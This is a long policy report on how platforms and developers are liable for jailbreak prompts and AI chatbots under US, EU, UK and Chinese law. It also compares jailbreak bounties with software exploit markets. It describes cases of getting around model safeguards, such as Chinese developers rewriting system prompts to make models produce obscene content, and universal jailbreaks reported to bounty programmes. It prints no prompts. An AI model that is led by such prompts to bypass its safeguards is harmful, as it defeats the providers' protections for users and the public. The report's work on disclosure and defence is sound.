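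A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends them to use it for a federal violent crime or knows that they plan to. Section 230 wouldn't block a prosecution under this law. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak to get it fixed lacks that intent, even if a stranger later misuses it.

Relay would also have to show that a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 the Florida judge in the case against Character.AI said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that they do.

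### The duty to take down intimate images

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, contains the most specific removal duty in US law for these platforms. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, sites that mainly carry user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from sites that don't comply.

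Under the Act, people depicted on a site like Civitai can require it to act, which previously only the payment companies could do. They don't have to prove that the site knew about the image or meant any harm. But a site isn't liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, so it may find it easier to delete whatever anyone reports than to check.

The duty is also limited to images. A victim can have a fake picture removed from the gallery, but the Act doesn't require the site to remove the LoRA that produced it, because that file isn't an image. The same is true of a text prompt on Shelf. Relay may fall outside the removal duty too, if it sends each picture privately to the user who asked for it and doesn't run a public gallery. The user who then posts the picture elsewhere commits the crime, and the victim has to send a separate request to every site where it appears.

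## Duties in the EU, the UK and China

In the US, Section 230 usually protects a site from liability even if it ignores a warning about a harmful prompt. An EU site that does the same can lose its protection, and a British one can face a large fine. In China, courts have sentenced the developer and the operator of a chatbot app to prison over what their system prompts made a model write. The EU, the UK and China have no general ban on jailbreak prompts, so a site's duties depend largely on what a prompt is for and whether the site only stores it or also runs it.

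### The EU's layers of duties

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers any site that offers its service to people in the EU, including one run from the United States. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, describe it as a set of immunities and obligations, many of which apply only to certain kinds of service.

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that stores users' prompts isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it finds out, it stays protected if it acts quickly to remove the material. Article 8 stops authorities from requiring a site to monitor everything its users post. A site that voluntarily tests every prompt, as PromptBase promises to, doesn't lose this protection by testing, but it has to act on any illegal material it finds.

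The shield covers only information that users provide. A chatbot store can claim it for the system prompts its users upload, but it has a weaker case for a bot's answers, which the store produces by running the model. A site can also lose the shield by actively promoting an item. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay couldn't use an earlier version of the shield for offers it had helped sellers present or promote. A site whose staff chose a "jailbreak of the week" would run a similar risk.

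The EU's Digital Services Act requires all hosts, however small, to accept and decide on reports of illegal content (Article 16) and to give users reasons for removing their material (Article 17). Larger platforms have further duties, including explaining the main factors behind their recommendations (Article 27). A site like FlowGPT would have to disclose that views and votes move a bot up the homepage, but it wouldn't have to change the ranking.

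Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers. Before a business can sell there, the marketplace must collect its name, contact details, proof of identity and payment account, and make an effort to check them. This duty probably wouldn't affect ClawHub, because it doesn't sell the skills it lists.

Articles 27 and 30 exempt small firms, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The exemption doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, so PromptBase could qualify if Stokes still runs it more or less alone. Kaon AI, which owns Emochi, is probably too big.

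Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their design creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. No dedicated prompt site appears to be close to that size. ChatGPT almost certainly is, but these duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated.

### Whether a jailbreak prompt is illegal content

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or "in relation to an activity". OpenAI's terms of service are a contract, so a prompt isn't illegal content merely because it makes ChatGPT do something OpenAI forbids.

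Breach of a contract with OpenAI is a weak basis for treating a prompt as illegal content. The person who uploaded the prompt may have no contract with OpenAI, and if a breach were enough, any company could decide what is illegal online. For example, a hotel could forbid bad reviews in its booking terms and then report every bad review as illegal content.

The words "in relation to an activity" cover some prompts and services. They fairly clearly cover an advertisement for stolen API keys, because a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise selling access codes for breaking into computer systems. A listing that offers a prompt for writing emails in a bank's name relates to fraud, which is a crime throughout the EU. The case for including a general-purpose jailbreak is much weaker, because such a jailbreak also has lawful uses.

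A site can still ban jailbreaks in its own rules, as PromptBase does. The Act allows this but requires the site to apply its rules fairly and to give the uploader reasons. A model provider's terms therefore matter on a prompt site mainly if the site adopts them.

### One notice from report to decision

Suppose an Irish bank finds a listing called "Bank security alert writer" on Shelf, the fictional site that only stores prompts. According to the description, the prompt produces emails that the bank's customers will believe, and ChatGPT won't refuse to write them.

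The bank's fraud team submits a notice through Shelf's online form, giving the address of the page, the reasons for the notice, a name and email address, and a statement that it believes the notice is accurate. Shelf must confirm receipt and then decide on the notice promptly and objectively, though the Act sets no deadline in hours or days.

The bank gave two reasons. The first is that the prompt breaks OpenAI's rules, which doesn't make it illegal. The second is that the listing offers a tool for defrauding the bank's customers. Under Article 16, a notice gives a site knowledge of illegal content only if a careful site could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Shelf can easily recognise it from the title and description, so it should remove the prompt.

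Shelf then tells the bank what it decided and how to challenge the decision. It also tells the uploader the facts and the legal ground for the removal, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the removal.

If Shelf ignored the notice, it would lose its protection from liability for that prompt. A defrauded customer would still have to show that Shelf was liable under national law. Separately, a regulator could fine Shelf up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to run a proper notice system.

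If the same prompt were titled "Gets any answer from ChatGPT" and its description didn't mention banks, a reviewer could no longer easily see a crime, and Shelf could probably leave it up. Sellers can avoid many notices by rewording a prompt's title or description, much as one GPT Store builder republished a bot without "jailbroken" in its title.

### Who is responsible for a bot under the AI Act

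The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models rather than posts. It applies to foreign companies that supply them in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Most of its duties fall on a "provider", who develops a system or has one developed and supplies it under their own name, or on a "deployer", who uses a system other than for a personal, non-professional activity.

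Suppose Anna, a hobbyist, publishes a bot on Poe that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic is the provider of the model. Poe is most naturally the provider of the system, since it runs the bot on its site under its own brand. Anna has written a system prompt, which doesn't change the model. If she isn't acting commercially, she is probably neither a provider nor a deployer. A company that uses her bot to answer customers is a deployer, but someone who chats with it for fun is not.

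The Act doesn't mention chatbot stores, so how it applies to them is partly uncertain. If Anna sold access to the bot under her own name, a regulator might treat it as a separate system and her as its provider. She could also become a provider by giving the bot a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. But the amendments of July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses like recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

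The EU regulation that made these amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also divides supervision between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions. It would normally oversee OpenAI's bots that run on its own models, while national authorities would oversee Poe when it runs another company's model.

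Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The mark could help a site identify a deepfake, but it doesn't show whether the person depicted consented.

### The EU's ban on undressing systems

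The amendments banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Commission hadn't proposed either ban. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

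The text adopted by the European Union prohibits supplying such a system if its purpose is to make this material. It also prohibits supplying one if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An ordinary image generator is therefore legal if its provider takes reasonable measures to prevent this use.

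Jailbreak prompts matter to the second test. According to the regulation's introductory text, providers should consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, and typing a prompt requires no technical modification. If a prompt that undresses people circulates publicly, the provider will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse. Providers must also take reasonable steps to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so prompt sites could become a useful source for them to monitor.

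The ban applies to AI systems, and a text prompt isn't one. A LoRA like those on Civitai probably isn't one either, so a site that only hosts LoRAs may be outside the ban. A site that also lets visitors generate images with them supplies a system. The ban doesn't cover generated text, so it excludes a role-play bot that writes sexual stories about a real person.

The ban on use applies only to deployers, a category that excludes people who use AI for personal reasons, such as a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photo. Those cases are left to national criminal law.

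The ban also expands what counts as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. An advertisement for an undressing app now relates to a prohibited product, so a victim can report it to the store without relying on the store's own rules. A large company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can encounter what other users have posted. These include prompt marketplaces, skill registries and chatbot stores with user-made bots. Small firms are not exempt, but a site's measures only have to be proportionate to its size and risks.

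A site must assess how people could use it for illegal purposes before anyone complains. For "priority" offences, which include fraud and child sexual abuse, it must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering related material, and remove that material quickly once the site knows about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a site up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

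British law is clearer than EU law about prompts meant for fraud. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an "article", which can be electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it for that use. Offering the "Bank security alert writer" would probably count as this crime, which is one of the priority offences that sites must look out for. Offering a general-purpose jailbreak usually wouldn't count, because its author may not know or intend that anyone will use it for fraud.

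Sites covered by the child-abuse reporting rules must also register with the National Crime Agency and report any child-abuse material they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

Since June 29, 2026, sites have also had to remove intimate images, and any copies they identify, within 48 hours of a report from the person shown. The US Take It Down Act sets the same deadline. A site can decline if it thinks the image isn't intimate or the report didn't come from the person shown or someone acting for them. Ignoring an Ofcom order to correct the handling of such images is a crime unless the site has a reasonable excuse.

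Chatbots that don't let users share anything have largely been outside the UK's Online Safety Act. In April the government gained powers to change that, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that AI chatbots are "set to be brought into scope" of the Act's rules on illegal content.

### British offences for tools, manuals and site operators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, but its parts take effect on different dates. The official text of August 25 still listed the offences on child-abuse image generators, manuals and site operators as not in force. These offences take effect only when the government sets a date.

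| Conduct | Longest sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | 3 years | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for child-abuse images | 5 years | Not in force as of August 25, 2026 |
| Possessing a guide to making child-abuse images | 3 years | Not in force as of August 25, 2026 |
| Running or moderating a site in order to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | Not in force as of August 25, 2026 |

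Making an AI image of child sexual abuse was already a crime in Britain. The new offences target people who supply the means to make one. A prompt or a tutorial on adapting a model could count as a guide to making such images, even if the person who has it never makes one.

Both tool offences cover a "thing", which includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". This is a much broader term than the EU's "AI system". A LoRA would count as a "thing", and so might a text prompt written to make an image generator undress someone.

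The test for undressing tools is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that someone was supplying the tool to make undressed images of people. An uploader who tags a LoRA of a celebrity "sexy" could therefore be guilty despite adding a disclaimer. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.

A site that hosts a tool for someone else has a defence similar to the EU's shield. The site doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and if it removes the file promptly after finding out. The defence doesn't apply if the uploader was acting under the site's authority or control, so a site that commissioned the tool couldn't use the defence. If a company commits one of these offences, any director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it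 is guilty too.

The offence for running a site covers people who maintain, moderate or control access to it, as well as owners. A volunteer moderator could go to prison for up to ten years, but only if they acted with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse, not if they were just careless or overworked.

Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence to create or request an intimate fake of an adult without their consent, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Someone who posts a content bounty for a fake nude of a real woman without her consent could therefore commit a crime even if nobody makes the image.

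### China's rules for AI services

China places more of the responsibility on whoever runs the model. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, treat the company offering a service as the producer of the content, even if it gets its model from someone else through an API. A company that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, improve the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their accounts.

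Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026), legal scholar Wang Xiaohua said the measures call for closer oversight of developers and operators, and that companion apps should regulate their prompt settings during development.

China has since added rules for services that imitate people and build emotional relationships with users. Five government departments issued the rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15 (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). According to Latham & Watkins, the rules prohibit providers from generating obscene or violent content, among much else. The prohibitions also cover political speech, such as material that "violates socialist core values", so the duties that restrict abuse also serve state censorship.

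Chinese courts have applied civil law to AI platforms too. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a platform had infringed copyright because users could type "Ultraman" and get pictures of the Japanese superhero, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

### The Alien Chat case

Two people in Shanghai began developing the AI companion app Alien Chat with others in May 2023 and released it that June. The app used a language model from outside China without the required security assessment or registration, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Police detained the pair in April 2024. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan (roughly $500,000).

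The Xuhui District People's Court found that the developers had written and changed system prompts to get around the model's ethical limits so that it could keep producing obscene content. According to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), they also promoted the app with a popularity ranking of characters and rewards for authors. Other sites attract users in similar ways, but in this case the methods formed part of the case against the app's operators.

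Prosecutors relied on a random sample of 150 paying users. Experts classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chats, or 29%, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. Because the sample included only paying users, it doesn't show how common such chats were among the roughly 92,000 people who used the app without paying.

In September 2025 the court convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced the developer to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months. They appealed. A defence lawyer said his client hadn't intended to create a pornographic chatbot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Intent was important because people can loosen a companion bot's restrictions to make it livelier without wanting it to write pornography.

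The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on January 14, 2026 and adjourned to get expert opinions on the technology. After a second hearing in May, it gave its final judgment on December 3. It changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*).

Another court has explained more fully why it holds the developer responsible for what a model produces. In Yuyao, in eastern China, a former game company programmer named Zheng and five others built a service that used rewritten system prompts and ready-made characters to generate sexual chats and pictures. It produced more than 370,000 still images but earned only about $24,000, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The court sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and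 ten months, and none appealed.

The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within the framework the defendants had built, so the defendants controlled the output and counted as its producers. One judge added that sentencing should distinguish public distribution from private chats and take into account how easily AI can produce huge numbers of images.

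Under this reasoning, Relay, the fictional site that runs prompts for its users, would have trouble blaming the fraudster or the model for an illegal answer if its own staff had written the jailbreak. A chatbot store that runs strangers' system prompts has a better defence, because it didn't design each bot. But it still chooses the model, sets the filters and can switch the bot off, so a Chinese court might find that it had enough control.

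People who sell instructions without running a service can also face charges. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) records convictions in China of people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. China bans pornography broadly, including much that adults can legally read or make in the EU and the UK, so these convictions are weaker evidence of how a Chinese court would treat someone who sold a prompt for malware or fraud.

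### The three approaches compared

| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a site must act | After a notice or once it knows; the largest must also assess risks | Before complaints, by assessing and reducing risks | Whenever it finds illegal output from its service |
| A general-purpose jailbreak prompt | Not illegal just for breaking a provider's terms | Usually legal, unless supplied for a crime such as fraud | No specific ban, but using one to sell obscene output can mean prison |
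| Undressing tools | Ban on AI systems since December 2, 2026 | Offence covering programs, files and services since June 29, 2026 | Criminal law on obscene material |
| Who answers for a bot's output | Mainly the system's provider, but unsettled for user-made bots | The site, under its safety duties; managers for some crimes | Whoever runs the service, especially if they wrote the system prompt |

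How much these rules affect a site also depends on where its operators live. The EU requires foreign sites to appoint a legal representative there, but a hobbyist in another country may ignore this. Britain's offences on AI tools can apply to British citizens and companies that act abroad, but police would still have trouble acting against a foreign seller. Zheng's group ran its service on a platform outside China and charged users in dollars, but Chinese police could arrest all six members because they were in China.

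## What exploit markets teach

Software companies compete with spies and criminals to learn about flaws in their own products, partly by paying the people who find them. Some AI companies now also pay for jailbreak prompts. These payments can give the companies early warning of dangerous weaknesses, but probably take few jailbreaks out of circulation. A jailbreak is usually easier to copy and adapt than a software exploit, and the weakness behind it is usually harder to fix completely.

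### Who buys software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw, for example to read the messages on someone's phone. Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the maker, or sell an exploit to a broker or to criminals.

Software makers usually pay much less for flaws than brokers do. Mozilla's bounty for flaws in its Firefox browser is the longest-running, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions since December 2017, for a total of $599,695, or about $447 per flaw. Serious flaws can earn far more. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its own systems, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

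Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments and their contractors, without telling the software's maker. They used to keep their prices private, but in November 2015 the broker Zerodium published a price list. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) called this an exceptional move. By 2019 Zerodium was offering $2.5 million for an Android exploit, according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019). 9to5Mac reported that in 2024 its competitor Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits. The Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised $20 million.

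These are offers, and actual sale prices may be quite different. Operation Zero's chief executive said his competitors probably paid more than their public lists suggested, according to SecurityWeek. But *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned survey that separates offers from reported sales, includes only $900,000 for the exploit used on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. Its example from a criminal forum is an exploit for FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, offered for $30,000.

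### Why secrecy is worth money

An exploit loses most of its value once the product's maker learns about the flaw and fixes it. Every extra buyer who uses it makes discovery more likely, so brokers pay for exclusivity. The broker Crowdfense offers its largest rewards for "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to Security Affairs. Faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the life of phone exploits and increased brokers' risks, according to ForkLog.

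Insiders can also breach secrecy. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

Coordinated disclosure is the alternative to selling a flaw in secret. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, takes only the data needed to prove it, and waits to publish until the maker has had time to fix it. In return, the maker should reply, fix the flaw promptly, warn users and credit the finder. Finders often set a deadline so that a maker can't keep a flaw quiet forever by ignoring the report.

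Fixing one product may not be enough. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that the attack combined a mistake in OpenAI's login system with a flaw in an image decoder used by the company's forum. The operating system Debian lacked a security fix for the decoder. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers submitted a proposed change to OpenAI's code from an employee's account.

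### How long flaws stay secret

The best-known evidence comes from a study by the research organisation RAND, which its lead author presented in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017). The researchers had access to more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and their exploits. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days (Federal Times, *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers*, 2017). A quarter became public within 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years (Technology Decisions, *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*).

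Rediscovery matters as much as lifespan. If two people rarely find the same flaw, a government that keeps one secret exposes its own citizens to little extra risk, and a maker that buys one has probably removed it from the market. RAND estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in a study of browsers and Android phones from the same year as RAND's, put rediscovery at 15% to 20%.

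The difference grows over time. If the annual rate r stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within t years is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

Over five years, that comes to about 25% at RAND's rate and 56% to 67% at the higher rates. The flaws RAND studied may have been unusually hard to find, because they came from a private group that developed exploits.

Both studies predate AI tools that search code for flaws. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox. Mozilla confirmed 22 security flaws, 14 of them high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). If many people run similar tools on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects this to produce many more disclosures that involve several companies.

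Bounties find flaws that software makers miss. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the Chrome and Firefox programmes in 2013 and found that each had produced about a quarter of the flaws listed in its browser's security advisories over three years. Each programme cost less than $600,000 over that period, which was good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. But these results don't show that bounties outbid brokers, since many participants may never have considered selling to one.

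### How jailbreaks differ from flaws

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Usually a specialist, increasingly helped by AI | Little for weakly guarded models, a lot for the best-guarded ones |
| Cost of copying | Low once the exploit is public, though it may need adapting | Almost nothing |
| Who can fix it | The maker, and then users have to install the update | The provider, but only on models it runs |
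| How complete the fix is | Usually complete for that flaw | Often partial, because another wording may work |
| Whether it works elsewhere | On products that share the code | Sometimes on several companies' models |

The skill needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. Many of the people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were probably amateurs. But when 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard, none found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, which made the task harder. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026).

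Some methods also work across companies. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that affected several AI services. No single provider could fix them for everyone, much as OpenAI alone couldn't fix the image decoder for every site that used it.

Providers have an advantage over software makers because they can update a hosted model for all users at once. But the fix may also affect harmless requests. Anthropic says it blocked a reported method for getting around the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in over 99% of cases, but that doing so flagged more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

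Old jailbreaks can also survive from one model to the next. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, tests new models against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is a large improvement, but the figure for Fable 5 is a minimum because 0DIN had little time to test it before Anthropic suspended access. 0DIN also sells testing services, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the remaining jailbreaks.

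### What the jailbreak bounties pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered large rewards for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for invited researchers who broke safeguards the company hadn't yet released. OpenAI (2025) offered the same amount for one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the reward.

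| Programme | What it pays for | Reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
| 0DIN, October 2026 | Jailbreaks of commonly used models from many companies | Usually $500 to $1,000 | Most adults who can prove their identity |

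OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer and finding, so a winner couldn't publish the jailbreak or explain to other researchers how it worked.

The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes ordinary jailbreaks. It pays for other problems, such as hidden instructions that take over a user's agent and leak private information. OpenAI may also reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix, but it decides case by case. The jailbreak used in the earlier example to write emails in a bank's name would therefore have no guaranteed reward. In summer 2026, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, but the safeguards it concerns don't cover ordinary fraud.

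0DIN has a broader scope. Its *Program Scope* lists prices of $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, though the programme's terms allow up to $5,000 for those 0DIN rates as high severity. Finders must keep their submissions secret for two weeks, or until public disclosure if they sign a contract. 0DIN then tries to contact the model's provider, which can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes a model jailbreak only once it judges that the problem no longer materially affects mainstream models.

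0DIN partly resembles a broker because it also makes money from jailbreaks while they are secret. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a paid service that gives companies nearly 500 unpublished tests drawn from the bounty. Unlike Zerodium, 0DIN notifies the provider and sells the tests for defence, but every customer with access could leak them.

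Providers also look for jailbreaks that nobody reports to them. Anthropic pays outside companies to monitor public forums and black markets. It also accepts reports from anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on a public site, so a prompt marketplace could report one when it removes the listing.

### Whether a bounty can outbid other buyers

A $1,000 bounty is worth about 23 days of revenue to the hypothetical access reseller who takes in $1,299 a month. If a jailbreak lasts only a week, as criminals often report, it supports about $300 of sales, so even 0DIN's modest reward could pay better.

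The price offered for a jailbreak may matter less than the conditions for getting paid. Mozilla's 0DIN requires a government identity document before it pays and excludes people who exploit a jailbreak for their own gain. Someone selling illegal services anonymously on Telegram is unlikely to give Mozilla identification. They could also keep selling access after reporting the jailbreak, at least until the provider blocked it.

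Hobbyists may be easier to persuade to report jailbreaks. Someone who would have posted a jailbreak on Reddit for free gains at least $500 by reporting it to 0DIN, which also offers public credit. OpenAI's larger reward is harder for hobbyists to get because applicants have to describe their affiliation and experience. It may also appeal to them less because they have to keep their findings secret and can't show off what they found.

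The high-paying programmes therefore probably attract mostly researchers who wouldn't have sold to criminals, and many of them might have reported a serious jailbreak without being paid. The money can still get them to spend weeks on a problem they would otherwise have ignored, and so can contests. A new contest from the security company Gray Swan offers $300,000 for breaking leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

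Buying a jailbreak also removes less from the market than buying a typical zero-day. If ten wordings of the same method work and a provider buys one, criminals can still use the other nine unless the provider fixes the method itself. Under 0DIN's rules for repeat discoveries, the second person to report a low-severity problem gets half the reward and the third gets a fifth, provided nobody has already made it public.

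### Whether to publish a working jailbreak

Supporters of full publication argue that companies neglect problems they can keep private. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who, in July 2026, documented several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. In December he said one still worked and the company wasn't answering his emails. This is his account, but similar complaints are common in software, where the threat of publication gives companies a reason to reply. Publication also lets other providers check their own models and outsiders test a company's claims.

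Those claims can be hard to verify without details. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, posted screenshots in June 2026 that he said showed Fable 5 giving useful answers on subjects such as explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

The case against publishing the full text is stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Users can respond to a published software flaw by switching off the affected feature or installing an update, but the victim of a fraudulent email can't do anything to the model that wrote it. The jailbreak text may also work on other companies' models, including open-weight copies that no provider can update. Taking the page down later may not help either. *Old exploit database finds its way online again* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that after the exploit site 0day.today disappeared in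 2025, researchers recovered and reposted most of its collection.

A compromise is to publish which models are affected and how serious the problem is, but withhold the prompt until the provider has responded. This requires a common measure of severity. Anthropic has proposed one for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of finding, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing that existing tools don't, Anthropic rates it as informational, however public it is.

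### Export controls that caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software" to the control list, largely to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They also added technology for developing such software, which could include details of an exploit.

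When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign company or discuss it with a colleague abroad. The department withdrew the proposal, and the US pushed for changes to the agreement. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents.

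A ban on supplying text that gets around a model's safeguards would risk the same mistake, because it would cover 0DIN's researchers as well as criminals. Exempting private reports to providers would solve only part of the problem, since academics publish jailbreaks and 0DIN supplies tests to other companies. Britain's Fraud Act avoids much of this problem because guilt depends on what the supplier knows or intends.

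In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to an AI model itself. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat.

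Hall attributed the order to Pliny's public jailbreak, but Anthropic's more detailed account points to the Amazon report. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but it says government researchers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

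Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing flaws. Like the first Wassenaar rules, this attempt to restrict attackers also took a useful tool away from defenders. A shared severity scale might have helped the government distinguish this case from a more dangerous jailbreak before it acted.

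### Legal protection for AI researchers

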